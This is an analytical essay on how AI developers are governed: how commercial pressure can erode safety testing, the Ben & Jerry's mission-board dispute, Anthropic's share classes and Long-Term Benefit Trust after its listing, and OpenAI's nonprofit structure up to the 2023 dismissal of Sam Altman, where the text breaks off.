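An investor can cause a cut in safety spending without asking for one. Suppose a private AI developer uses 10,000 of its 100,000 chips for safety experiments. People charged with protecting its mission choose most of its board, but the company is running out of cash.

| What happens | Who decides | What the board could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With nine months of cash left, the company seeks $20 billion | The chief executive proposes it and the board approves | Approve only if safety research keeps at least 10% of the chips |
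| An investor offers the full sum if a new model goes on sale by September | The investor sets the condition and the chief executive accepts | Reject the deadline, even if that means raising less money |
| The company buys 50,000 more chips and uses them all for the new model | The head of research | Ask for monthly figures and restore the safety team's share |
| The safety team gets five weeks for tests that used to take eight | The head of product | Insist on eight weeks |
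| The shorter tests find nothing alarming | The chief executive approves the release | Halt the release |

The safety team still has 10,000 chips, but its share has fallen from 10% to under 7%. It has also lost more than a third of its testing time. The investor never mentioned safety, and each manager can give a sensible reason for what they did.

The board can act most easily at the start, before anyone has promised a release date. By the end, halting the release could cost the company $20 billion, and the only test report the directors have contains no bad news. To find a reason to halt, they would have to know which tests the team left out.

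OpenAI's rules are stronger in some of these situations than in others. According to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the company's original plans, OpenAI's directors must put the charitable mission ahead of shareholders' interests in safety and security decisions. Releasing a dangerous model would clearly count as such a decision. It is less clear whether dividing up a delivery of chips would, and a head of research under pressure may not think of it as a safety decision.

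### Changes that no vote records

Commercial pressure can override a board openly. Investors might threaten to withdraw their money unless the directors reverse a decision to delay a model. The directors know what has happened and can resist or resign, and outsiders may hear about it. Commercial pressure can also change a company gradually through hiring, promotion and deadlines, without any single decision for the directors to oppose.

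A company can shrink safety's share of its staff by hiring for other work, even if it dismisses no one, and can shrink safety's share of its computing power by buying chips for other uses. Employees who joined to build products may also care less about the company's original purpose, especially if they arrived after it became famous.

Managers can more easily show the value of launching a popular product on time than of delaying a launch to investigate a possible danger, because they can rarely prove that a delay prevented an accident. If a company more often promotes the managers who launch on time, its senior ranks will slowly fill with people who favour speed, even if nobody intends that.

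Commercial pressure can quickly reduce safety testing by shortening deadlines. A team that had eight weeks to test a model may get five because a rival has just released a product, and five weeks may then become normal. Staff learn which tests they can finish in that time and stop proposing the others.

Trustees could respond by choosing directors who ask what share of staff and chips the safety team gets, how much time it has for testing, and why it drops a test. Even then, the directors might misread the figures, since a team with better software may do in five weeks the testing that used to take eight.

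The research on amoral drift provides less evidence of gradual change than its name suggests. In Hart and Zingales's model, a single takeover bid can make a careful company careless. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes companies slowly losing their social missions, but its main example is a fight that lasted a few days. Gradual change is easy to imagine at any growing company, but hard to measure.

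### What could weaken the pressure

A company with plenty of cash can avoid the funding round in the example. It can also pay new staff and suppliers in money, so it need not create as many superstakeholders. Since its listing, Anthropic can refuse an investor's conditions more easily than most companies. But cash does little to reduce the influence of a supplier whose chips a company cannot replace, and Anthropic faces large computing bills. OpenAI still wants more money, and Eldar and Ørberg think its push towards a stock market listing adds to the pressure for profit.

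A company could also change what its superstakeholders stand to gain. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers giving employees more shares if the company meets its safety goals over three years, and fewer if it has accidents. But safety is hard to measure, so whoever measures it would have great power over employees' pay. A three-year scheme would also give a researcher little reason to worry about a danger that might take ten years to appear. Companies have tried similar schemes for environmental and social goals. Research cited in the chapter found that executives nearly always hit their targets, which suggests the targets were easy.

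Another proposal is a loan that turns into shares if the founders abandon the company's mission. Existing shareholders would then own less of the company, so employees and suppliers with shares would have a reason to defend the mission. The company could also use the borrowed money to pay people in cash. According to the chapter, private companies probably could not find enough lenders who care about the mission. A listed company such as Anthropic could offer these loans to the general public, though it might find few lenders at a low interest rate.

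Eldar and Ørberg argue that Anthropic's structure makes it harder to justify a controversial military contract, because the company exists to develop AI safely and, unlike OpenAI, cannot defend the contract as a source of income for a charitable parent. They see Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as a sign of this difference and of the company's willingness to risk revenue. The dispute is some evidence that commercial pressure does not always determine what a company does, but Anthropic's founders might have taken the same position without a trust.

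Employees can also use their power to protect safety work. Hart and Zingales's reasoning suggests that a safety specialist will feel more responsible than a small shareholder does, because she knows that losing one of 50 specialists would matter, while a shareholder who is one of a million can assume that selling her shares won't.

An employee who objects to a shortened safety test faces a harder choice if she owns shares in the company, because the delay she demands may reduce her own wealth and her colleagues'. If she resigns in protest, she may force the company to reconsider, but she will no longer be there to object to the next shortened test, and her replacement may not know that the test used to take eight weeks.

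## The case that independent guardians can defeat their own mission

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) argue that mission guardians can hurt investors badly and still leave the mission worse off than if they had done nothing. People who trust guardians and people who expect commercial pressure to overwhelm them both tend to assume that guardians who stood firm would help the mission, but Fried and Reiter doubt it. Their main evidence comes from the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's.

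### Guardians who answer to nobody

Mission guardians do not answer to investors, and a company cannot easily reward them for serving the mission. It can tie a director's pay to profit, but it has no agreed measure of benefit to humanity. Fried and Reiter call guardians "agents without principals", meaning they act for others but nobody in particular can instruct or dismiss them.

Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little and give in to commercial pressure, but think the same freedom also lets them do too much. A trustee can pursue a cause she cares about, overestimate her power or ignore the cost without losing anything herself.

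Guardians are meant to give up profit for the mission, so harm to investors would not by itself make the arrangement a failure. Fried and Reiter reserve the term "double trouble" for cases in which guardians harm or endanger investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted. Their two examples are OpenAI's failed dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 and the case of Ben & Jerry's.

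They also expect the risk to grow over time, because guardians choose their own successors. Later guardians may interpret the mission in a way nobody foresaw when the company first granted these powers.

### The bargain of 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978, and the company became known for its progressive politics as well as its ice cream. By 1999 its shares had lost almost half their peak value. Unilever, a consumer goods group, bought it in 2000 for $326 million, according to Magic Baltimore's *Ben & Jerry's sold for $326 million with 1 condition*. The sale required an independent board to protect the company's social mission.

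The board had 11 seats. Unilever filled two of them, one with the chief executive. The other nine directors elected their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could have one of them removed. The agreement divided power as follows.

| Matter | Who had the main say |
| --- | --- |
| Choice of chief executive | Unilever, after consulting one or two board members |
| Finances and daily operations | Unilever and the chief executive |
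| Social mission | The board, working with the chief executive |
| Use of the brand, including licences | The chief executive, but the board could block uses it reasonably thought would damage the brand's integrity |
| Charitable giving | The board |

Apart from the charitable giving, the board could not direct the company's money or staff. A licence to sell ice cream abroad was both a commercial matter and a use of the brand, so each side could claim the final decision.

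For about two decades, Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's board settled their differences in private, though the directors considered suing Unilever more than once. During this period, Ben & Jerry's released flavours in support of progressive causes. In 2008, its chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board later said in court papers that Unilever dropped the plan after the directors objected.

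### The decision on Israel

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold the ice cream under licence since the late 1980s, including beyond Israel's 1967 borders. In July 2020, the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements there. Anuradha Mittal, the board's chair since 2018, also ran a nonprofit called the Oakland Institute. Zinger kept selling in the settlements. Fried and Reiter explain that Israeli law forbids companies from refusing customers because of their location, so the only lawful way to stop selling in the settlements was to leave Israel.

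On 19 July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The board had made this decision, but the chief executive's staff ran the website. The chief executive added a line against the board's wishes, promising that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board told NBC News that this was not its position.

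Unilever took most of the blame. More than 30 American states had laws against doing business with companies that boycott Israel, and at least half a dozen of them ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Republican senators demanded an investigation. Zinger, a licensee who had needed Ben & Jerry's consent to continue, sued. In June 2022, Unilever settled by giving him ownership of the business in Israel and the territories, with the right to run it indefinitely under the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names.

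The board sued Unilever a few days later and settled that December. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million for human rights groups that Mittal would choose, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent, and agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers. The two sides soon disagreed about these promises too. An arbitrator found in 2024 that Unilever had reasonably rejected Mittal's first choice of groups, and the board filed a new lawsuit that November. The directors also accused Unilever of censoring statements about Gaza and Donald Trump, which it denied. In June 2025, Unilever stopped paying the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the brand's charity, about $5 million a year, saying the trustees were resisting an audit.

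### How the owner prevailed

Unilever separated its ice cream brands into The Magnum Ice Cream Company in December 2025 and kept a 19.9% stake, Marrow reports in *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. Magnum promptly changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws. A new nine-year term limit, which counted years already served, disqualified Mittal and two other independent directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two directors the owner had chosen.

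The directors challenged these changes in court, and in August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth (Claims Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). He found that the 2000 agreement gave neither the independent directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. He let the directors contest the new eligibility rules in their own names and allowed claims over missed payments to proceed.

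Within days, the company named three new independent directors and said it would replace the foundation. In *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), Cohen said the appointments were improper, while a spokesperson said they followed the merger agreement. Mittal has also sued both companies for defamation, and Magnum has accused her of abusive and discriminatory conduct, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026).

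In late October 2026, the founders were exploring a plan to separate the brand from Magnum and give its employees shares. Magnum replied that Ben & Jerry's was not for sale, as Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand* reports, and the plan cannot proceed without Magnum's approval. Cohen said all he could do was try to build public pressure on Magnum to sell, according to Reuters' *Les fondateurs de Ben & Jerry's envisageraient une opération*.

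Fried and Reiter describe the Ben & Jerry's directors as fully insulated, meaning that the owner had no agreed way to remove them, but Magnum removed them anyway. Fried and Reiter reply that the legality of the move is in dispute, and that for more than four years everyone had treated the directors as impossible to remove. But the August ruling went mostly against the directors. These later events therefore fit Fried and Reiter's view no better than they fit the view that commercial owners eventually get their way.

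Some of the activism has continued since the old board left. A company spokesperson told Food Processing about recent stands on voting rights and immigration enforcement, and a flavour tied to a campaign called "Fudge Fascism" (*While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight*, 2026). That list is hard to reconcile with Cohen's claim that the brand now avoids criticising the Trump administration. An owner may tolerate activism that helps to sell ice cream, and the owners fought hardest over a stand that could lose them a market.

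### How much of the harm the guardians caused

Fried and Reiter write that Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the battle, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. The directors probably caused only part of this loss. Unilever's shares fell by as much as 6% in July 2021, wiping out almost $10 billion, but the company released disappointing results at about the same time. The headline of the news report Fried and Reiter cite for the fall attributes it to rising commodity prices. New York's pension fund sold $111 million of shares, less than 0.1% of the company. Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement in 2022, but by then he had also failed to buy a large business from the drug company GSK. The lawsuits and bad publicity certainly cost Unilever something, though nobody has separated that cost from its other losses.

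The other half of the "double trouble" argument is better supported. The directors wanted the ice cream out of the settlements, and Zinger can now sell it there indefinitely. But he was already selling it there before they acted, and an ordinary board would presumably have renewed his licence, so the directors mainly lost the chance to refuse renewal later. They also won some promises of money for Palestinian causes and took a public stand, which Fried and Reiter acknowledge in a footnote may have been what they cared about most.

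Fried and Reiter also argue that the decision fell outside the company's historical mission, which centred on matters such as sustainable farming and charity, and that it breached a requirement to be nonpartisan. The directors could answer that the company's articles also spoke of eliminating injustice in "local, national and international communities". But if Fried and Reiter are right, the directors failed at a project of their own, and the original mission may have done rather well under them for twenty years. That would be awkward for Fried and Reiter's account, though it would still be a warning that guardians can drift from their mission.

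Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, but he does not say which dispute or for which side. Most of the paper's facts come from court filings and news reports that others can check, but several of those filings are Unilever's own legal arguments, so the harsher judgements of Mittal deserve some caution.

### From ice cream to AI

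Fried and Reiter found only three companies that combine profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission sharply conflicts with profit. One of the three, Anthropic, has had no public breakdown. They leave out Hershey and Novo Nordisk because the trust that controls Hershey and the foundation that controls Novo Nordisk depend on those companies' profits. The distinction is reasonable, but it removes two long-lived examples from a very short list.

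Both fully insulated boards failed, which makes a very low risk of failure unlikely, but two cases are too few to distinguish a moderate risk from a near certainty. If such boards had a 40% chance of breaking down, both would fail about one time in six. If the chance were 90%, both would fail about four times in five. Fried and Reiter themselves say that guardians might work well for a period, or even indefinitely.

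The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's also lasted 21 years before its public breakdown. If the next two decades turn out to be the most dangerous period in AI development, an arrangement that lasts that long might be enough. But quiet years don't show that guardians are effective, because guardians who never test their powers have quiet years too. The evidence for the best-known victory from this period, the Waterbury factory, is the board's own account.

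The subject of the dispute also matters. The directors could not have used an experiment to decide whether to sell ice cream in a settlement, and their decision set them against state laws and a large part of the public. A similar backlash is less likely against guardians who delay an AI model, because they can point to test results and few customers would boycott a company for being too careful. It is still possible, because tests often leave the size of a danger uncertain, and some safety decisions, such as refusing military work, are openly political.

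The failure may also have come from unclear limits on the directors' power. The Ben & Jerry's directors could announce a boycott but could not carry it out, because Unilever controlled the staff, the money and the deal with Zinger. Fried and Reiter mention in the same footnote that the directors may have misjudged the limits of their power. If that was the main problem, the remedy might be to divide powers more clearly, so that guardians either can carry out their decisions or know that they can't.

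### The price of a kill switch

Fried and Reiter prefer a different remedy, the kill switch in Anthropic's 2023 design, which lets shareholders dismiss the guardians. Guardians who can be dismissed should be more reluctant to start a fight they cannot win, and investors can end one that has already begun. Fried and Reiter expect any company that installs guardians in future to copy the kill switch.

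But Fried and Reiter acknowledge that the same fear also discourages guardians from useful fights. A kill switch makes guardians less likely to do too much but more likely to do too little. They think this drawback is tolerable because conscience, or fear of public anger and government intervention, would usually keep investors from using the switch when humanity was really in danger. They expect investors to use it mainly against guardians who were being unreasonable.

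That works when everyone can see the danger. Suppose instead that delaying a model would cost shareholders $10 billion, and that the model might do $5 trillion of damage to outsiders. The delay is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 0.2%. The trustees put it at 1% and the shareholders at 0.1%, and no available test can settle which is closer. The delay prevents an expected loss of $50 billion by the trustees' estimate but only $5 billion by the shareholders', so the shareholders think the trustees are being unreasonable. Safety decisions that need guardians will often involve this kind of disagreement, since a danger obvious to shareholders would worry an ordinary board too.

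The shareholders might never have to vote. Trustees who expect to lose the vote can approve the release and keep their seats for a more important dispute. Outsiders would see that the trust had never clashed with its investors, but could not tell whether the trustees agreed with the release or were afraid to oppose it.

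## Who can remove Anthropic's trustees and directors

Anthropic's shareholders can no longer strip the trustees of their powers without the founders' approval. Fried and Reiter recommended a kill switch held by investors, and as late as June 2026 Fortune (2026) described a rule that let a supermajority of investors end the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* reported in November, the month the shares began trading, that ending the trust now requires the approval of all seven co-founders as well as a majority vote of shareholders. The change therefore shifts some power over the trustees from outside investors to the people who run the company.

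### Five classes of share

Anthropic set out five classes of common stock in its October 2026 registration statement, and only Class A carries both a general vote and a claim on profits.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None on general matters | Yes, the same as Class A |
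| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, from a single share | No |
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, but has no general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The founders hold the Class F share through Founder LLC, where each continuing founder has one vote, as Financial Express explains. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can therefore direct 50.1% of the general vote. The founders also vote their own Class A shares, so their actual majority is larger. Benjamin Mann, who joined in January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member of Founder LLC.

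Anthropic told investors that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also warned that the arrangement could lead to decisions that hurt the value of investors' shares, even in the long term, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The founders at least have to persuade one another, whereas Musk needs nobody's agreement at SpaceX.

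Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares when their holder sells them to an unrelated buyer, so such a buyer of Google's stake could vote it even though Google cannot. The sale would not weaken the founders' control, because it would only spread the same 49.9% of the vote over more shares.

### Four seats out of seven

The shares determine who can remove whom.

| Post | Who fills it | Who can remove the holder |
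| --- | --- | --- |
| Three directors | The general vote | The founders, through Class F |
| Four directors | The LTBT, with a further approval for one seat | The LTBT |
| Trustee | The other trustees | The other trustees, by declining to renew a one-year term |
| Chief executive | The board | A majority of the board |

The trust has a one-seat majority on the board, with four seats to the founders' three. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on the final prospectus and credits a bot as co-author, notes that one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. The trust can therefore fill only three seats freely, the same number as the founders, and whoever gives the additional approval has a say over who would break a tie. If the founders, or directors they had elected, held that power, they could hold out for someone unlikely to vote against them.

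The trust also took years to gain a majority of the board. Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it would start with one of five seats, then gain a second and a third as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. That December, a spokesperson confirmed to TheWrap that the trust still elected only one director. According to Zinner, it has had the right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston says its appointees became a majority on 14 April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

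Kingston says Anthropic had promised this majority by September 2027, so the company was well ahead of its deadline, though the deadline was generous. For two and a half years after Anthropic announced the trust, the trust's appointees could not outvote the other directors, and they had been able to for only seven months when the shares began trading. Anthropic's conduct before April 2026 is therefore poor evidence of what a trust with a board majority can achieve.

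Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Neither made his career in AI research, so like most directors, they will depend on Anthropic's own staff to interpret test results.

Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because the trust elects most of its board. Such companies need not have a fully independent nominating committee, and Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. She is one of the seven founders and the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Only independent directors sit on the committees that oversee the accounts and executive pay.

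### How trustees choose one another

The trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote. One of the five seats was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. With four trustees, any two can block an appointment. Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit.

Short terms are meant to make trustees review each other's work regularly. Investors and founders have no vote on a trustee's renewal, which protects her from them, but she has little protection from the other trustees. If she thinks they are too friendly with management, she could lose her seat within a year.

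The company can advise on these choices but cannot veto them. Under the terms that Morley and colleagues described, trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive about appointments. They must now also give the nominating committee advance notice, so Daniela Amodei will learn whom they have in mind before they appoint anyone. The trustees are also entitled to advance notice of certain important board actions, which gives them a chance to object or to replace a director.

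Trustees can also be taken to court. The 2023 agreement gave the right to enforce the trust's terms to the company and to groups of shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough, but not to members of the public, whom the trust is supposed to benefit.

thezvi complains that the LTBT looks like a body for good corporate governance and not one for AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. In late 2023, the trustees had included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group, as TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* noted. The complaint has some force, because trustees who cannot judge a technical risk must choose directors on other grounds, such as reputation. On the other hand, a trustee's main job is to pick directors who will ask hard questions and stand by the answers, and a safety researcher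 may be no better at that than anyone else.

### The votes needed to end the trust

In 2023, Anthropic's lawyers described three ways to change the trust. One was the kill switch. The other two required the trustees to agree on a change with either the shareholders or, until the trust gained its board majority, the directors.

Anthropic did not say how large a majority of shareholders the kill switch required. AI Lab Watch objected in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that nobody could tell from the published information whether the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. It later quoted a threshold from the company's charter in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Holders of 85% of the general voting power could make the change, or a combination of separate votes could, including three-quarters of most voting preferred shares. AI Lab Watch was not sure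 that this was the rule Anthropic had described.

Under an 85% rule, anyone with just over 15% of the votes can save the trust. That rule would have protected the trust in a dispute with a few investors, but perhaps not in one where nearly all of them stood to lose money. The rule that NPR reports protects the trust even if every investor opposes it, as long as one founder refuses to join them.

The second part of that rule is the majority vote of shareholders, and NPR's wording is unclear about how to count it. The founders' power depends greatly on how that vote is counted.

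| If the count includes | The founders would need |
| --- | --- |
| The Class F share | Nobody else, since they already have 50.1% |
| Class A shares only | Most employees and some outside investors |
| Employees' Class E shares | Enough employees to make up a majority |

The middle row uses a rough estimate of the founders' and employees' combined vote. Anthropic has about 13 billion shares outstanding, and Amazon and Google hold 28% of them as non-voting shares. The founders have about 1.7 billion of the rest, and employees have perhaps 2.5 billion. Together, these make up a little over two-fifths of the Class A votes. Some of those holdings are options that do not vote yet, and excluding them would lower the figure. Excluding other partners' non-voting shares from the total would raise it.

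Thezvi writes that the founders can overrule the trust "with the employees", which suggests that employees' votes count in some form and that the founders cannot do it alone. Harvard professor Roberto Tallarita similarly told NPR that the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". On this reading, the press accounts are mostly consistent, because the 85% rule is the old one, and the founders' approval and the employees' votes are two parts of the new one.

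Class E votes mostly reflect employees' pledges to charity, so if they decide whether the trust survives, the outcome could depend on the staff who have given up the most money. These employees may well care more about safety than the average employee does, but those who plan to fund good causes with Anthropic shares also have an unselfish reason to want a high share price.

### A dispute over a three-month delay

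Suppose that in spring 2027, Anthropic's tests of a new model give unclear results. The four directors the trust elected want three more months of testing. The founders think two weeks is enough, and a rival is about to release a similar model.

The board votes four to three for the delay. Changing one director's mind would reverse the result, so the founders would probably try that first. They know far more about the model than an outside director does, and they can offer a compromise, such as six weeks of testing or an early release to a few customers. If one of the four accepts, the founders win without anyone changing the trust, and the public may never hear of the disagreement.

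If all four refuse to give in, the founders could try to replace them, but with 50.1% of the vote they can dismiss only the three directors who already agree with them.

The chief executive might also stall. The trust could not dismiss him, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but the four directors could. They would then face the problem OpenAI's board faced in 2023, when it fired its chief executive and nearly all the staff threatened to leave with him.

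Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, spent that weekend assuring investors and customers that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with the company while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she thought it could happen. Israel had a good case at the time, because the trust elected only one director, but it now elects four, so Hadfield's answer looks better.

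The founders could next ask the trustees to replace one of the four directors. The trustees can remove a director they elected, so they could end the delay in an afternoon if they gave in to the founders. They could also use this power to remove a director who had sided with the founders, although the model might already be on sale by then.

The last resort is the kill switch, which all seven founders would have to agree to use, so any one of them could save the trust by refusing. If each had a 20% chance of refusing and decided independently, the chance of at least one refusal would be 79% (1 − 0.8⁷). If they always decided as a group, it would be only 20%. The true figure is probably between the two, and perhaps nearer 20%. The founders left OpenAI together and have stayed united since, and by then they would have argued about the delay for weeks and settled on a common position.

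They would then need the shareholders' approval. A listed company usually takes weeks to arrange a shareholder vote and has to explain what the vote is about. Anthropic would be saying publicly that it wanted to abolish its safety trust because the trust's directors had asked for more safety testing. Customers, regulators and its own researchers would read that explanation. Much of the three months would also have passed before anyone voted.

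Delaware law could also make it harder for shareholders to end the trust's powers, because the board normally has to propose a charter change and the trust's directors could refuse. Shareholders can bypass those directors only if the charter already says the trust's powers end after a particular vote. Anthropic's original design let shareholders act without the trustees' consent, so the new charter probably has a similar provision.

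The switch is therefore poorly suited to dealing with a single delay and makes more sense against a trust that the founders expect to cause trouble for years. Trustees who know this may hold back even if nobody mentions it.

No such dispute has become public. Stavros Gadinis, who directs a centre on law and business at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped Anthropic hold back its Mythos model. "But this was at a moment when they felt they were leading the pack," he added. One would also expect agreement if the founders controlled the board by themselves, so the episode is little evidence of what the trust can do when the founders object.

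### What founders and staff stand to lose

The listing raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, and a private sale to seven companies at the same price raised another $26 billion. The banks that managed the listing then used their option to buy extra shares, which brought the total to nearly $120 billion. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion after fees and payments to existing shareholders who sold. At the offer price, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including stock options and restricted shares, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

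The Paypers reports that the founders together own about 10% of Anthropic, worth roughly $150 billion at that price. According to WGCU, they sold more than 23 million shares in the listing. That was under 2% of what they held. NPR reports that the 5,300 employees' holdings are worth an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average, though individual amounts vary widely. Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their shares on the first day.

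Tallarita worries that these fortunes rise and fall with the share price, and that an expensive safety decision would push the price down. On the second day of trading, the shares fell from $97.17 to $88.91, and each founder lost about $2 billion on paper. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the new wealth to change the company's culture as well, by raising "the temperature and egos and sense of stakes".

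It is less clear that a founder with $20 billion will give up safety to keep another $2 billion, especially after promising to give most of the money away. The incentive may be stronger for an employee with $2 million in shares who hopes to buy a house next year. Employees can act on that incentive by threatening to leave, and they may also have a vote on the trust's future.

Dario Amodei replied to such doubts on the day of the listing. He said Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe, and "will not bend to either business nor political pressure". He argued that the money raised would make this easier. He may be right, but he is one of the people the trust is meant to check, so his promise is a reason to trust him rather than the structure.

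### Suppliers with shares but no votes

Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's outstanding shares and Google owns 13.4%, according to figures Zinner takes from the final prospectus. Some reports give lower figures, close to 11% and 10%, because they also count options and restricted shares in the total. Either stake is larger than the founders'. The shares in the private sale, which also carry no general vote, went to Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and a subsidiary of the chipmaker TSMC.

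Five of those seven buyers already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Their contracts give them rights that their shares do not, such as conditions on when Anthropic can draw financing and remedies if it fails to pay rent. Zinner cautions that there is no evidence that a supplier has used these rights to pressure the company.

The listing removed some of these conditions. Google had agreed to provide another $20 billion if Anthropic met certain terms, and AMD had agreed to provide up to $5 billion as it delivered chips. They paid $12.5 billion of that at once by buying shares. A supplier can threaten to withhold only the financing it hasn't yet paid.

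Anthropic still has to pay its computing bills. Besides what it owes Google and Amazon, it has committed $31 billion to Microsoft and up to $86 billion to Nscale and Lambda, two smaller firms that rent out Nvidia chips. Its commitments total roughly $900 billion, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Its reserves at the end of June plus the proceeds of the listing would cover that year's bills more than three times over.

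A founder who claimed in the spring of 2027 that a three-month delay would bankrupt the company would be exaggerating. But a long pause could, as could a series of delays that let rivals take its customers. More than $800 billion falls due after the first year, and Anthropic can pay it only if sales keep growing quickly. Its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 was nearly four times what it had been a year earlier. Directors who approve such contracts limit, years in advance, how long a later board could afford to wait.

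### When the founders leave

The founders' special vote and employees' Class E shares will both expire once most of the founders have gone. Ordinary shareholders will then elect three directors without the founders outvoting them, and the trust will still elect four. Thezvi concludes that the trust will run Anthropic from that point, but adds that this should happen well after Anthropic expects the "singularity", a runaway acceleration in AI progress.

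The board will also split into three groups of similar size, with three-year terms that end in different years. Companies once widely used this arrangement to resist hostile takeovers, because a buyer cannot replace the whole board at once. On a board of seven, someone who won every seat up for election would still need two annual meetings to gain a majority. With the trust in place, no buyer could gain a majority anyway, so the staggered terms matter mainly if the trust loses its powers.

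Anthropic has also planned for the Class T share going to someone with no commitment to the mission. The directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. But much like the directors of any other public benefit corporation, they would have a duty that hardly anyone can enforce.

If ending the trust takes the approval of every founder still at the company, each founder's departure makes ending it easier. With four founders left instead of seven, and the same 20% chance that each would refuse, the chance that at least one refuses falls from 79% to 59%. If it takes the approval of all seven original founders, the first death could make the trust permanent. The trustees would then be as hard to dismiss as the Ben & Jerry's directors once seemed, but they would choose the board that controls the company's money and staff.

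## Whether OpenAI's nonprofit could use its control

Unlike Anthropic's trustees, who have never fought the company's managers in public, OpenAI's nonprofit board did so in November 2023 by dismissing Sam Altman. Nobody outside the board had the legal power to reverse the dismissal, but Altman was back in less than a week. OpenAI has since changed its structure, and two state attorneys general have tried to give the nonprofit powers it can use in practice.

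### From charity to capped profit

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop AI for humanity's benefit without having to earn a return. Its donors gave about $130 million of the $1 billion they had promised. Elon Musk, a co-founder, gave $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

In 2018, OpenAI published a charter with an unusual promise about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI wrote that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of that project succeeding within two years.

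Keeping that promise could mean giving up most of the business. But OpenAI itself would judge whether a rival shared its values and how close the rival was to AGI, and no outsider had a clear way to enforce the clause. A board that wanted to keep competing could decide that the rival was too careless or that AGI was three years away. OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause.

OpenAI could not raise enough in donations to pay for the computing power it wanted, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later ones. Someone who invested $10 million in the first round could therefore collect up to $1 billion, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The press later reported that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would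 double them about every four years.

The nonprofit's board governed the subsidiary. Only a minority of directors could own a stake in it, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission. OpenAI advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

### Five days in November 2023

The board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever and the three outsiders made a majority, and they could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's approval. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board. The directors chose their own successors, so no investor could replace them.

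| Date | What the board did | What others did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Friday 17 November | Dismissed Altman, removed Brockman as chair and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive | Brockman resigned |
| Saturday 18 November | Discussed bringing Altman and Brockman back, according to press reports | Investors and employees pressed for their return |
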